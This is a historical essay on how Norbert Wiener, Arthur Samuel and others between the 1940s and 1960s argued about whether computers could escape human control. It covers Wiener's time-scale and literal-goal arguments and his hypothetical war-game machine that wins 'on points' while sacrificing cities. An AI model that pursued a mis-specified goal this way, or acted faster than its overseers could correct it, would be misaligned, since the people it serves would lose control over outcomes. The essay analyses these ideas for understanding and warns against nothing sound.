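# How Mid-Century Engineers, Military Analysts and Cyberneticists Reasoned About Machine Takeover

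## Computers, air defence and the fear of machine control after 1945

Machine takeover is a state in which machines, not people, effectively determine important outcomes, either because the machines act against human wishes or because people have stopped deciding. Novelists and satirists had imagined this since the mid-nineteenth century. Between the late 1940s and the end of the 1970s, people with first-hand knowledge of computers also considered the possibility, and they disagreed sharply. Some thought the idea was confused because a machine does only what its programmer tells it to do. Others expected machines to become too fast, too literal or too clever for anyone to correct. Many worried more about people relying on machines than about the machines themselves.

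Most of the argument took place within and between three communities. Computer engineers designed the machines and wrote the first programs for them. Military planners and analysts worked out how the United States would detect and respond to a Soviet nuclear attack. They included Air Force officers and civilians at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation funded largely by Air Force contracts. The cyberneticists studied control and communication in animals and machines, a field that the mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named cybernetics in a 1948 book. They were interested in how both living things and mechanisms can steer towards a goal. At conferences sponsored by the Macy Foundation between 1946 and 1953, they debated how far a brain resembles a computer and whether a machine can learn from its surroundings, as the historian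 Thomas Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM.

The boundaries between engineers, military analysts and cyberneticists were loose, so a person's employer is a poor guide to what that person thought about machine takeover. John von Neumann, the mathematician whose 1945 design most later computers follow, was in discussion with the future cyberneticists while he wrote it, and he later advised the Air Force on missiles. RAND employed programmers who were trying to make computers reason.

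### The stored-program computer

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) explained digital computers to philosophers by comparing them to a human clerk who calculates with paper, pencil and a book of rules. The clerk's paper corresponds to the store, a set of numbered positions that each hold a number. An executive unit does the individual operations, such as adding, and the control makes the machine carry out its instructions in order. The book of rules is also stored there, in code. In Turing's example, 6809430217 is an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back in 4302. The final 17 identifies the operation. "Programming" a machine to do a task meant putting the right table of instructions into it.

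Conditional jumps are the instructions that matter most for the question of control. If a certain position holds a zero, the machine jumps to another part of the instruction table; otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. Such instructions let a computer repeat a group of steps until some condition holds, and take one course or another depending on intermediate results that no person has seen.

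In earlier machines people had done part of this work. The Harvard Mark I, a wartime calculator, read its arithmetic orders from punched paper tape. To repeat a sequence, the staff glued the ends of the tape together, and when the repetition finished the machine halted and an operator put in the next tape. Operators could keep up because each pass took minutes. ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania completed for the US Army in 1945, ran too fast for that, so its designers moved control into the wiring, which staff replugged for each problem. Von Neumann's plan for its successor, EDVAC, then put arithmetic and control into one sequence of coded instructions, held in the same numbered memory as the data. Haigh and Mark Priestley trace these steps in *Where Code Comes From*, published in Communications of the ACM, and date the first run of a program in the new style to April 1948, on a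 converted ENIAC. Such a machine is usually called a stored-program computer, although Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, complain of endemic confusion about what the phrase covers.

By the end of the 1940s, people no longer took part in the individual steps of a calculation because they were too slow. During the 1950s, translating programs, the best known of which is IBM's FORTRAN of 1957, began turning formulas into numerical instructions, so programmers also no longer had to write, or even read, the instructions that the machine executed.

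A program could also change the contents of the store as it ran, which made possible the learning machine, a program that changes its own policy in the light of its past results. The standard example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which Gilbert Burck (1964) described in the business magazine *Fortune* in *Will the computer outwit man?* One routine recorded past positions and their outcomes, and another adjusted how the program appraised a position. The program was soon beating Samuel consistently.

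### The shrinking warning time

The time for decisions about nuclear war also shrank in these years. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to cross the Arctic. Waters writes in *Space Heritage* that the Air Force wanted three to six hours' warning, enough to disperse its own bombers, launch interceptors and start civil defence. In 1952 a summer study group of twenty engineers and scientists at MIT recommended a chain of radars across the far north, the Distant Early Warning Line. By the time President Eisenhower approved it in 1954, planners were aiming for at least two hours' warning of a supersonic attack. Even with that much warning, staff could not plot and pass on radar reports quickly enough by hand, so the Air Force built a computerised air defence system, SAGE, to help them.

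Missiles cut the warning time for an attack from hours to minutes. An intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to reach its target, and radar can detect it only after part of that time has passed. In the late 1950s General Earle Partridge, who commanded the joint air defence of the United States and Canada, admitted to having "no radar to detect missiles and no defense against them", as Time reported. The radars that the Air Force then built were meant to give at least fifteen minutes' warning. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the official account of those radars, describes this figure in an almost cheerful tone, noting that bombers and interceptors could still take off and scatter to other bases if the warning reached units thousands of miles away within seconds.

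American weapons were speeding up too. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the early Atlas missile took hours to launch, while its successor, Minuteman, took about a minute. The faster launch left less time for anyone to reconsider.

Fifteen minutes had to cover detection, checking, the decision and the sending of orders. Every minute a computer saved on the other steps strengthened human control by giving the person deciding another minute. But the computer also weakened that control, because the same person now depended on it for nearly everything he knew about the attack and had little time to doubt it.

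### Butler's machines and Lovelace's remark

Those who argued about machine takeover after 1945 drew on two ideas from the previous century. The first came from Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand who had just read Darwin. In June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a mock-solemn letter to a Christchurch newspaper, in which he argued that people were building their own successors as masters of the earth. He wrote that machines evolve because people keep and improve the useful ones, so human choice takes the place of natural selection. Eventually, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

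Butler argues that machines would not need to fight people and would treat them well, because they depend on people for fuel, repair and reproduction. Nobody has to choose machine rule, since each improvement serves some human interest when it is made. He ends the letter by calling for all machinery to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, our servitude has already begun and we are "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage". His serious claim, which does not depend on the Darwinian framing, is that a society can lose the ability to do without its machines well before any machine is intelligent.

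Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea through Butler's later work and into fiction. Two years after the first letter, Butler took a much friendlier view of machines, treating them as extensions of the human body. In the novel *Erewhon* (1872) he returned to the worry in economic terms: people profit from making machines that breed better machines, and the machines live on them like parasites while human powers waste away. E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) shows people who can no longer survive without the apparatus that feeds them, and Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", ends in revolt. Popular writers could thus draw on both kinds of takeover, by dependence and by rebellion, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

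The second idea, which opposes the first, comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but can do whatever people know how to order it to perform. She meant this as a caution against exaggerated hopes. In the same passage she also warned that people tend to undervalue a new thing once they discover they have overrated it.

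Turing discussed Lovelace's remark alongside a comment by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had pointed out that it left open whether some other machine might "think for itself". Turing agreed that Lovelace was describing what the evidence of her day supported, rather than stating a law for all machines. He answered the stronger claim that a machine can never surprise anyone by saying that machines constantly surprised him, often because he had not worked out what to expect of them. He thought the claim rested on a fallacy common among philosophers and mathematicians, that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Turing was right to distinguish a machine's obedience from its predictability, though a machine that surprises people need not be dangerous.

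After the war, people used Lovelace's remark to argue that a machine cannot threaten its makers because it can do only what people tell it to do. Lovelace was writing about what a machine can originate, not about whether it is safe. The argument for safety also assumes that people foresee what their orders entail, and Turing had just given reasons to doubt that.

### Giant brains

The public learned of the electronic computer in February 1946, when the Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed ENIAC to the press. The machine added 5,000 numbers in a second. It then calculated the path of a shell in twenty seconds, ten seconds less than the shell's flight would have taken. A person with a desk calculator needed about three days. A Philadelphia headline on 15 February read "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, collected 43 newspaper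 articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, and found that they repeatedly described the machine as a brain, a robot, a wizard or a child, and in one case as "a mathematical Frankenstein".

Some of this language came from people in computing. Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive and a leading figure in the new Association for Computing Machinery, called his popular 1949 book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*. He counted a machine as a brain if it could handle information, move it from one part of the machine to another and control the order of its own operations. By this modest standard, which newspaper readers could hardly have guessed, a home-made device with two light bulbs and a few relays was also a brain.

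The professionals quickly objected. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking, and John Mauchly, its co-inventor, told a high-school student that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". When the London *Times* wrote of an electronic brain that November, Hartree wrote to protest. The makers of business machines also had a commercial reason to object, because their customers' employees feared for their jobs. An article from Penn State describes a full-scale publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the image of the job-destroying brain. Paul Armer, who ran computing at RAND, later admitted that computer people, himself included, had rushed to say that computers only did arithmetic.

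That was a fair description of ENIAC's work for the Army but a bad one of the stored-program machines that followed, which compare and rearrange symbols as readily as they add. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and RAND's J. C. Shaw had a program, the Logic Theory Program, that found proofs for theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, at least one of them shorter than the original, as Burck reports. The profession had moved quickly from overrating computers to undervaluing them, the swing Lovelace had described. Its reassurance began as a reply to bad headlines, which does not make it false but does suggest that many engineers settled on their answer before examining the question.

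The headlines' effect on public opinion is harder to judge. Martin holds them largely responsible for the view of computers as "awesome thinking machines", which surveys still found among a significant number of people in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991. Her evidence shows what the papers printed and what some people later believed, but it cannot separate the influence of the press from that of decades of robot fiction, or from that of computers continuing to do things that had once required thought.

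### Three fears and a test

By the 1960s, "the machines will take over" could mean several things, and Burck distinguished three fears. The first was mass unemployment, which Burck dismissed, and the period's forecasts of it did prove wrong. The second was that computers would become so intelligent, even creative, that they would push most people into "a humiliating and intolerably inferior role". The third was abdication. The computer's neat, clean decisions would tempt people to hand over judgement they could have kept, and to let the machine settle moral and social questions as well. The second and third fears are the subject here because, unlike the fear of unemployment, they concern who determines important outcomes.

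Burck thought that the third fear would become academic if the second came true, because a machine with more brainpower than people would also have better judgement. That does not follow. A machine could be better than any person at finding means and still pursue an end that nobody wanted, and its ability would then make matters worse. The third fear can also come true without the second, since people can abdicate to a machine that has no intelligence. In one of the cases in Burck's article, a routine calculation plots the route of a highway from physical factors and leaves out how the road will change the look of the place. The harm comes from people accepting the answer as complete.

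Arguments about the future are easy to misjudge because people mostly remember the predicted date. It helps to separate each argument into its premises, the inference from them, and the outcome or date its author predicted. An argument *held up* if its premises and inference survived later evidence, whether or not the prediction came true on time.

Simon's best-known forecast got the date wrong, but its argument was sound. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he stood by this in 1964, although no program yet played much better than an advanced novice. He argued, roughly, that choosing a good move is a matter of searching through possibilities and appraising positions, which a program can do, so better programs on faster machines would overtake the best human player. No computer beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997, when IBM's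 Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, and programs on ordinary smartphones now beat grandmasters. Simon was thirty years out, but a sceptic who announced in 1967 that machines would never play championship chess would have been wrong. Simon's related hope, that such programs would show how people think, did much worse. Haigh observes in *Conjoined Twins* that the methods of modern chess programs are alien to anything likely to go on in a human mind.

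## Norbert Wiener's case that learning machines could escape effective control

Norbert Wiener took Butler's half-joke seriously and, between 1948 and 1964, developed it into an engineering argument. The fullest version is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture given in Chicago on 27 December 1959 and printed in *Science* on 6 May 1960. It makes two arguments that are not in his first book on the subject. The *time-scale argument* is that a machine may act faster than people can understand and correct it, so having the right to intervene is not enough. The *literal-goal argument* is that a machine may achieve the goal its makers gave it in a way that defeats what they wanted.

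Wiener came to the subject through his work during the Second World War on anti-aircraft guns, where he studied the mathematics of predicting where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Such a predictor extrapolates from the last stretch of the flight, using a method based on statistics from many earlier flights. In the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics* (1948), he pointed out that a machine could compile those statistics itself and so improve with experience. He therefore called the idea of learning machines as old as cybernetics.

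After the war Wiener refused to do more military work. When a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a wartime paper that would help with guided missiles, he declined, and the *Atlantic Monthly* published his letter in January 1947. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to a 1989 reprint of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), recalls that most of Wiener's scientific colleagues thought him an eccentric at best and took only his mathematics seriously.

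### Mechanical slaves

Wiener wrote in the 1947 introduction to *Cybernetics* that automatic control had made the dominance of machines, as Butler had imagined it, "a most immediate and non-metaphorical problem". He went on to discuss wages. A computer could serve as a factory's nervous system, taking readings from thermometers and photoelectric cells and driving motors in response. Wiener considered such machines the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. He expected the computer to devalue the human brain as the steam shovel had devalued the arm, at least for simpler and more routine decisions, until a person of mediocre attainments had nothing left to sell. He tried to warn the American labour unions and got a sympathetic hearing from one or two officials, who could take the matter no further. He feared that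 the new science would concentrate power in the hands of the unscrupulous, and had only "a very slight hope" that the good it did would outweigh this.

In this argument, the people who own the machines dominate, and the machines do only what their owners want. In a note on chess, the book describes a program that Wiener thought might play as well as "the vast majority of the human race", and he shows no alarm about it. The program tries every legal move and every reply for two or three moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and picks the move that leaves it least badly off after the opponent's best replies. It would never improve, because its scoring would stay as the designer had set it.

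### The monkey's paw and the djinnee

In 1949 an editor at the *New York Times* asked Wiener for an essay on what the ultimate machine age was likely to be. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the editor rejected the first draft, then rejected the second and asked for the first one back to combine them, and Wiener gave up. The newspaper first published extracts some six decades later. An eight-page typescript, *The Machine Age* (1949), survives in MIT's archives.

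The essay adds two ideas to those in *Cybernetics*. The first is that machines will do what people ask of them and not "what we ought to ask them to do", as quoted in Freethink. The second is about machines that learn. In extracts published by Vice, Wiener says that every degree of independence people give such a machine is "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes", and that a genie will not willingly go back into its bottle.

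A machine that does exactly what people ask is not defying them, so Wiener attributed literal obedience and defiance to different kinds of machine in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He called a decision-making machine that cannot learn "completely literal-minded" and compared it to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. In the story, a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that amount as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Wiener compared a machine that learns to the djinnee in the bottle, and thought it would "in no way be obliged" to decide as people would have decided.

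Wiener also gave a technical reason for worrying about learning. A designer can make a feature of a machine's behaviour a rigid *constraint* or only a *preference*, a statistical tendency that leaves other behaviour possible. If the rules of chess are not constraints and the machine can learn, he wrote, it "may change without notice" from a chess player into a machine doing something else entirely. Learning must therefore be unable to alter anything the designers want to keep.

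Yet in the same chapter he denied that machines were about to take over. A Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, had reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* in December 1948 and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would treat politics as a game and make the state the best-informed player. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to gain control over humanity on its own. He saw the real danger as some people using it to control the rest, or politicians governing by methods as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. He thought that something like this already existed on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of planners applying game theory, von Neumann's mathematics of conflict between opponents who each expect the other to play as well as possible. He also described armies, corporations and government bureaus as machines "of flesh and blood", which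 would likewise give wrong answers to anyone who asked the wrong questions.

The 1954 revision was milder than the original, which Heims finds more political and blunter. Wiener added that two meetings with business managers had made him less pessimistic. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he gave his "standard warning" at a management society's dinner some years after *Cybernetics*. He warned that automatic factories might arrive before society could provide for the workers they displaced, so a manager who heard him in those years would have thought he was mainly predicting unemployment.

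### A program that beat its programmer

In 1954 Wiener thought it was too early for a chess machine that learned. By the end of 1959 he had a working example in an easier game, Samuel's checkers program, which overtook its author after only ten to twenty hours of play. In his lecture, Wiener used it to challenge the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine can give out only what people have put into it. People commonly concluded from this that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who could interfere or change its policy whenever they liked. Wiener rejected both ideas, arguing that a machine can outgrow some of its designers' limits, which can make it both effective and dangerous.

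Wiener supported the thesis by distinguishing levels of policy. A player has tactics for the next move and a strategy for the game. Above these are the player's reasons for choosing that strategy, and above those is a judgement about how much of the past is still a useful guide. A simple game-playing program has a fixed strategy, and its opponent soon finds it rigid because a trick that has worked against it once will always work. Engineers had already built good machines with a fixed policy and were starting to build machines whose policy improved with learning. Wiener saw no definite limit to how far up the levels they could go, although he expected that the brain would remain better at some level for a long time.

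In a chapter he added to *Cybernetics* in 1961, Wiener used a fight between a mongoose and a cobra to illustrate how a learner can beat a non-learner without being any quicker. He thought the mongoose moves no faster than the snake. But the snake makes each strike as if it were the first, while the mongoose times its feints using an appreciable part of the fight so far. Eventually it catches the snake fully extended and bites through its brain.

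Wiener concluded from Samuel's defeats that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who made them. This claims too much. Although Samuel lost to his program at checkers, he could still stop, alter or erase it, and he rejected Wiener's conclusion himself. Wiener reported in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) that Samuel had not been an expert to begin with and could beat the program again after some more instruction and practice. The example does show that a programmer may be unable to foresee what a program does, or for a while even to match it. This becomes a loss of control only if the machine is connected to something that matters and its makers have too little time to notice what is going wrong. Most of the rest of the 1960 paper is about those conditions.

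### The switch and the missing information

Wiener's time-scale argument was that nothing guarantees people will understand a machine before it has finished its task, or even within a given number of generations. He conceded that they may well be able, in principle, to understand any machine they can build "sooner or later". But machines already worked much faster than people over a limited range of operations, so criticism of what they did could arrive long after it was useful. The argument applies to any machine that is faster than people at its task, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

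The delay gets worse when one program adjusts another, because the designer and the operator no longer effectively understand many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions, or what its moves are for. This makes it hard for them to foresee harm outside the game the machine is playing.

Wiener argued that being able to turn a machine off is not enough to control it, because human action is *feedback* action, which people steer by information about its results. He compared the person at the switch to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand up because his muscles, tendons and organs no longer signal the position of his body. Unlike a paralysed patient, he can act but does not know what to do. Wiener had drawn the same distinction in 1948 about artificial legs, which restored some of an amputee's power to move but none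 of the lost sensation, and so left the walker unsure of his step. Operators who have a switch but no timely information are like the ataxic patient, and a more powerful switch would not help them.

The argument amounts to an inequality, though Wiener did not write one. Let *n* be the time people need to notice that something is wrong, *u* the time they need to understand it well enough to choose a remedy, and *a* the time they need to act. Let *T* be the time between the start of the trouble and the point at which the harm is irreversible. People control the machine only if

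*n* + *u* + *a* < *T*.

A switch reduces only *a*. A faster machine shortens *T*, programs that write or adjust programs lengthen *u*, and a machine whose intermediate results are hidden lengthens *n*. Wiener retold the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy sets a broom to carrying water and cannot remember the spell to stop it. Even if the spell had been in his master's library, the boy might have drowned while looking it up.

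Wiener did not discuss an obvious reply, that people can stop a machine without understanding it. If factory staff halt the line whenever anything looks odd, *u* falls almost to nothing. This works where a false alarm does little harm, but it works badly where stopping is itself dangerous, as with an air defence system during an attack. Such systems were among those Wiener had most in mind.

Wiener also thought that trouble arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. An individual scientist is the faster one when he contributes to the growth of science, a process so slow that fifty years are like a day in a person's life. He can see only a small part of where his work is leading. Wiener asked scientists to try to imagine the rest, and not to assume that it must be best to use each new power as quickly as possible.

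### Unsold bottles and a victory on points

The literal-goal argument starts from an everyday case. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, an enormous stock of unsellable bottles has bankrupted him. He wanted profit but had the factory programmed for output, which is easy to measure and usually brings profit. Maximizing output served his purpose only as long as people would buy the bottles.

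The bottle factory example is a rather weak warning about computers, because people would easily notice the surplus bottles, and manufacturers had been ruining themselves by overproduction long before factories were automated. But it shows that Wiener's argument depends on few assumptions. The factory does not learn and has no intelligence, and the delay comes from slow news about sales, not from the speed of the machine.

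Wiener's other example was nuclear war. He thought learning machines would quite likely come to program "the pushing of the button", and that simpler automata were probably already in use in the field. A learning machine needs experience, but enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, and the techniques of such a war would in any case change before the machine could learn them. The machine would therefore have to train on a war game, as officers do. People write the rules that determine who wins the game. If those rules do not match what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

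In a made-up example, a game awards one point for each enemy airfield destroyed and deducts nothing for cities lost at home. One policy destroys forty airfields and loses two cities, while another destroys forty-five and loses fifty. The second scores higher, so a machine that learns from its scores will move towards it. This could happen without anyone wanting it, if the designers left out a deduction for lost cities because it seemed too obvious to mention. A human officer playing the same game would probably take those losses into account without being told. Wiener's remedy in *God and Golem, Inc.* was to include survival in the definition of victory, but this protects only against the omissions that someone has thought of.

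The two arguments depend on each other. A badly stated goal is only a nuisance if people can watch the machine and correct it as it runs, and their inability to interfere matters much less if the goal is exactly right. Wiener combined the arguments in the 1960 paper, warning that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

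### A handle in the car

*God and Golem, Inc.* discusses remedies in more detail. Wiener observed that people usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if something looks wrong, so the feedback passes through them. If engineers put the feedback inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it reaches its final goal, people lose the chance to turn back, and the designers have to foresee every step. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over if he saw it heading for a tree.

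Engineers of the time put much faith in "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump, for instance, can be built to empty itself instead of bursting when it breaks down. Wiener thought such devices legitimate and useful against a danger that people already understand, but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised. He accepted that they might be necessary to avoid a catastrophe but denied that they could be sufficient.

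Wiener recommended a mixed system in which a person acts as critic from an early stage. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose among them. A diagnostic machine could pick out signs for the doctor, and he saw no need for it to complete the diagnosis alone. This approach suits translation and most of medicine well because the critic has time to think, but it doesn't help in the case that worried Wiener most, in which a warning leaves only minutes to respond.

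### The clever slave

The paradox of the slave is the shortest and least developed argument in the 1960 paper. Wiener wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and completely obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". Wiener gave the example of a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman. The philosopher must often have directed his master's actions when he was supposed to be carrying out his master's wishes. Wiener thought that as machines came to work at a higher level, the machine dominance Butler foresaw would come nearer.

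Wiener did not explain why intelligence should make a slave less obedient. Perhaps the enslaved philosopher had wishes of his own and was clever enough to pursue them. That reason would apply to machines only if they acquired wishes, which Wiener did not try to show. Another possible reason, which applies better to machines, is that the Roman could not judge the advice he depended on. He would approve whatever the slave's account made look sensible, so the slave's judgement would decide the outcome even if the slave was entirely loyal. On this reading, the paradox is close to the time-scale argument, except that the master is ignorant rather than slow.

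The word "complete" also needs careful reading. One can imagine a machine that obeys its instructions to the letter and is extremely good at carrying them out. It would escape Wiener's contradiction, but like the monkey's paw, it could grant its owner's request in a harmful way the owner never intended.

### What learning adds

Much of Wiener's case does not depend on machines learning. The time-scale argument applies to any process that moves faster than the people in charge of it can respond, such as the broom or the bottle factory. The literal-goal argument applies to any program written to maximise a number. Even outdoing the designer does not require learning, since the fixed chess program of 1948 would have beaten most people, quite possibly including its designer.

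The claim that a machine can be original in its policy as well as its moves depends on learning. The designer of a fixed program writes the rule the machine follows, even if he cannot work out all its results, while the designer of a learning program writes only a procedure for finding a rule. The war game needs learning because nobody has the experience to write a good policy for nuclear war, so the machine has to discover one by playing. Learning also strengthens the time-scale argument, because an engineer can inspect a fixed rule before starting the machine, but a learned rule does not exist until the machine has trained, and it may change after the inspection.

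Wiener also changed his mind about how learning affects literal-mindedness. In 1954 he thought that only machines that could not learn were sure to be literal-minded. By 1964 he expected automation "in which the devices learn" to be just as literal as magic. His definition of learning explains the change. A system learns, he wrote, if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion of merit. Such a machine can be completely literal about the criterion and inventive about everything else, which makes it both the monkey's paw and the djinnee. This is a better argument than the one in the 1949 essay because it doesn't require the machine to defy its makers. They cannot tell what it will do even though it never departs from what they asked for.

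### "That will be suicide"

Wiener gave his last popular account of the danger in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview that U.S. News & World Report printed on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before he died. Asked first whether computers might some day get the upper hand, he said they definitely might, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". He said people worshipped gadgets, and some would prefer to leave decisions to the machine out of laziness or cowardice. If man turned out not to be smarter than the machine, the result in his view would be "suicide", not murder by the machine. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and said that if they did, it would be because people had stopped learning. He called a robot takeover of the earth science fiction, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike".

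Wiener had no doubt that people were already considering the decision to push the nuclear button from the standpoint of learning machines. He argued that an expert is someone with experience and that "there are no experts in atomic war", so programming war games with artificial criteria of success was highly dangerous. He called the tendency "top-level foolishness". He had heard people say that the country needed machines to tell it when to push the button. He wanted machines that would show what would happen if someone pushed it in many different circumstances and, above all, "tell us when not to push the button".

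He did not explain how a model of a war that nobody had fought could give reliable answers of either kind. A country that wrongly holds back may suffer terribly, but launching on a false alarm is worse because it starts a war and no one can recall the missiles. Showing the consequences also leaves people to choose the goal, and according to the literal-goal argument, the machine cannot help with that choice.

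Wiener's stress on laziness fits awkwardly with his 1960 paper. If laziness is the danger, alert and conscientious people are safe, and Wiener came close to telling the magazine so when he said that people who treat the machine as an extension of their own powers can keep it under control. But the patient with ataxia is trying as hard as he can to stand up, and on the time-scale argument diligent people also fail once the machine has started and they cannot follow it.

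The difference is partly due to audience, and the interview does contain a short version of the literal-goal argument. The theme of human failing was not new either. Wiener had blamed the greed of employers in 1948 and the misuse of power in 1954, and in *God and Golem, Inc.* he added a motive worse than laziness. He argued that people like to hand a dreadful decision to a device they cannot fully understand, because its apparent objectivity relieves them of responsibility. He compared this to the blank cartridges issued to a firing squad, and expected the official who pushes the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way.

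The two accounts are consistent if they apply at different moments. Laziness, or the wish to avoid blame, leads people to hand over a decision and to be careless about the goal. The machine's speed then prevents them from taking the decision back. On this view, people have dependable control only before they start the machine, so the interview's advice to stay alert is good at that stage but much less useful afterwards. The magazine's readers learned only the more comforting part of what Wiener believed, that they could keep the machine under control by regarding it in the right way.

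## The engineers' case that machines could not take control

Wiener based much of his 1960 paper on Arthur Samuel's checkers program, but Samuel thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Samuel published a reply, which he called a refutation, in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's paper. Samuel was an engineer who had spent eighteen years at Bell Telephone Laboratories, mainly on electron tubes, and worked on an early computer project at the University of Illinois before moving to IBM in 1949. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Sr., remarked that a demonstration of the checkers program would raise the company's share price by fifteen points, and it did. But Samuel (1983) recalled in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* that IBM disliked paying an engineer to play checkers. For a time he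 worked from eleven at night to seven in the morning, using computers on the factory's test floor.

Engineers and critics gave two different reasons for thinking that machines could not take control. Samuel argued that a machine, however capable, only carries out instructions. Others thought that machines would never be capable enough for the question to matter. Neither reason depends on the other, and they fit together rather poorly, because Samuel expected machines to become extremely capable and the second reason assumes they will not.

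### "A machine is not a genie"

In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. He added that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Wiener had attributed this belief to the man in the street, but Samuel was defending it as the author of the program in dispute. He argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer also wrote.

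Wiener had seen no definite limit to how far up the levels of policy a learning machine could go. Samuel agreed that machines would move up these levels. Burck reported in 1964 that Samuel expected programs that modify their own rules, programs that modify the way they modify their rules, and machines that program other machines or even design more powerful ones. But Samuel insisted that a machine could do none of this until someone had shown it how to proceed. By this reasoning, even a program written by another program still depends on earlier human instruction.

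Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A machine does nothing until a person has instructed it how to proceed.
2. Any aim it seems to have is therefore the programmer's, or follows from the programmer's aims by rules the programmer supplied.
3. An order to change the rules, or to write another program, is itself an instruction of this kind, so the second step also covers every later program.
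4. No machine, therefore, has a will of its own.
5. Only something with a will of its own could take control away from people.

The third step, which is the strongest, works like a proof by induction. If a person wrote the first program in a chain, and each later program comes from the one before it, then every program in the chain goes back to a person, however many levels are added. Anyone who imagines a machine waking up at some level of complexity has to explain what changes at that level.

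The induction establishes that the chain of programs starts with a person, but it does not establish that this person foresaw the final program, because each program also depends on the data it has processed. Samuel's own program, for example, replayed games from *Lee's Guide to Checkers*, in which experts had marked the good moves, and adjusted its criteria until it chose the experts' moves as often as possible. The material "put in" therefore included the judgement of players far better than Samuel.

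Samuel supported the fourth step with a dilemma. Anyone who thinks a machine could acquire a will, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as the machine's. He expected his readers to find both options absurd, but some of his colleagues accepted the second. Newell and Simon held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and everything afterwards depends on how he absorbs his experiences. On that view, people's intentions also derive from something they did not choose, yet nobody concludes that children cannot defy their parents. So the dilemma works only for readers who already share Samuel's view of the human will, and experience with computers could not have established that view.

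Samuel and Wiener's real disagreement was over the fifth step, which Samuel took for granted. Neither Wiener's bottle factory example nor his time-scale argument depends on machines having wills. Proof that machines have no wills would have refuted Wiener's remarks about clever slaves, but not most of his 1960 paper.

Samuel did answer the literal-goal argument. He agreed that people should be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, but found this no more alarming than setting a thermostat. Someone who wants the house at 70 degrees in the morning should not set the dial to 32, but once he has set it to 70 he can sleep without worrying that a genie in the furnace will come to prefer 32. He cannot interfere while he is asleep, but he does not need to, and Samuel thought the same was true of a computer that works too fast for people to interfere.

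This reply is right about thermostats, and it was right about nearly everything computers did in 1960. It works for a thermostat because the householder knows what temperature he wants and wants nothing else from the furnace. The designers of Wiener's war game don't know exactly what goal to set, and they want more from the machine than the goal they set.

### The same argument in Moscow

Samuel's argument probably seemed obvious to people who spent their days writing instructions and finding that the machine did nothing sensible until every one of them was right. The previous decade's publicity campaign against the "electronic brain" gives some reason to suspect that IBM's engineers said what IBM's customers wanted to hear. That explanation is less likely because S. A. Lebedev, who designed some of the first Soviet computers and had no customers to reassure, gave the same argument to a group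 of visiting American computer specialists in 1959, a year before Samuel published it.

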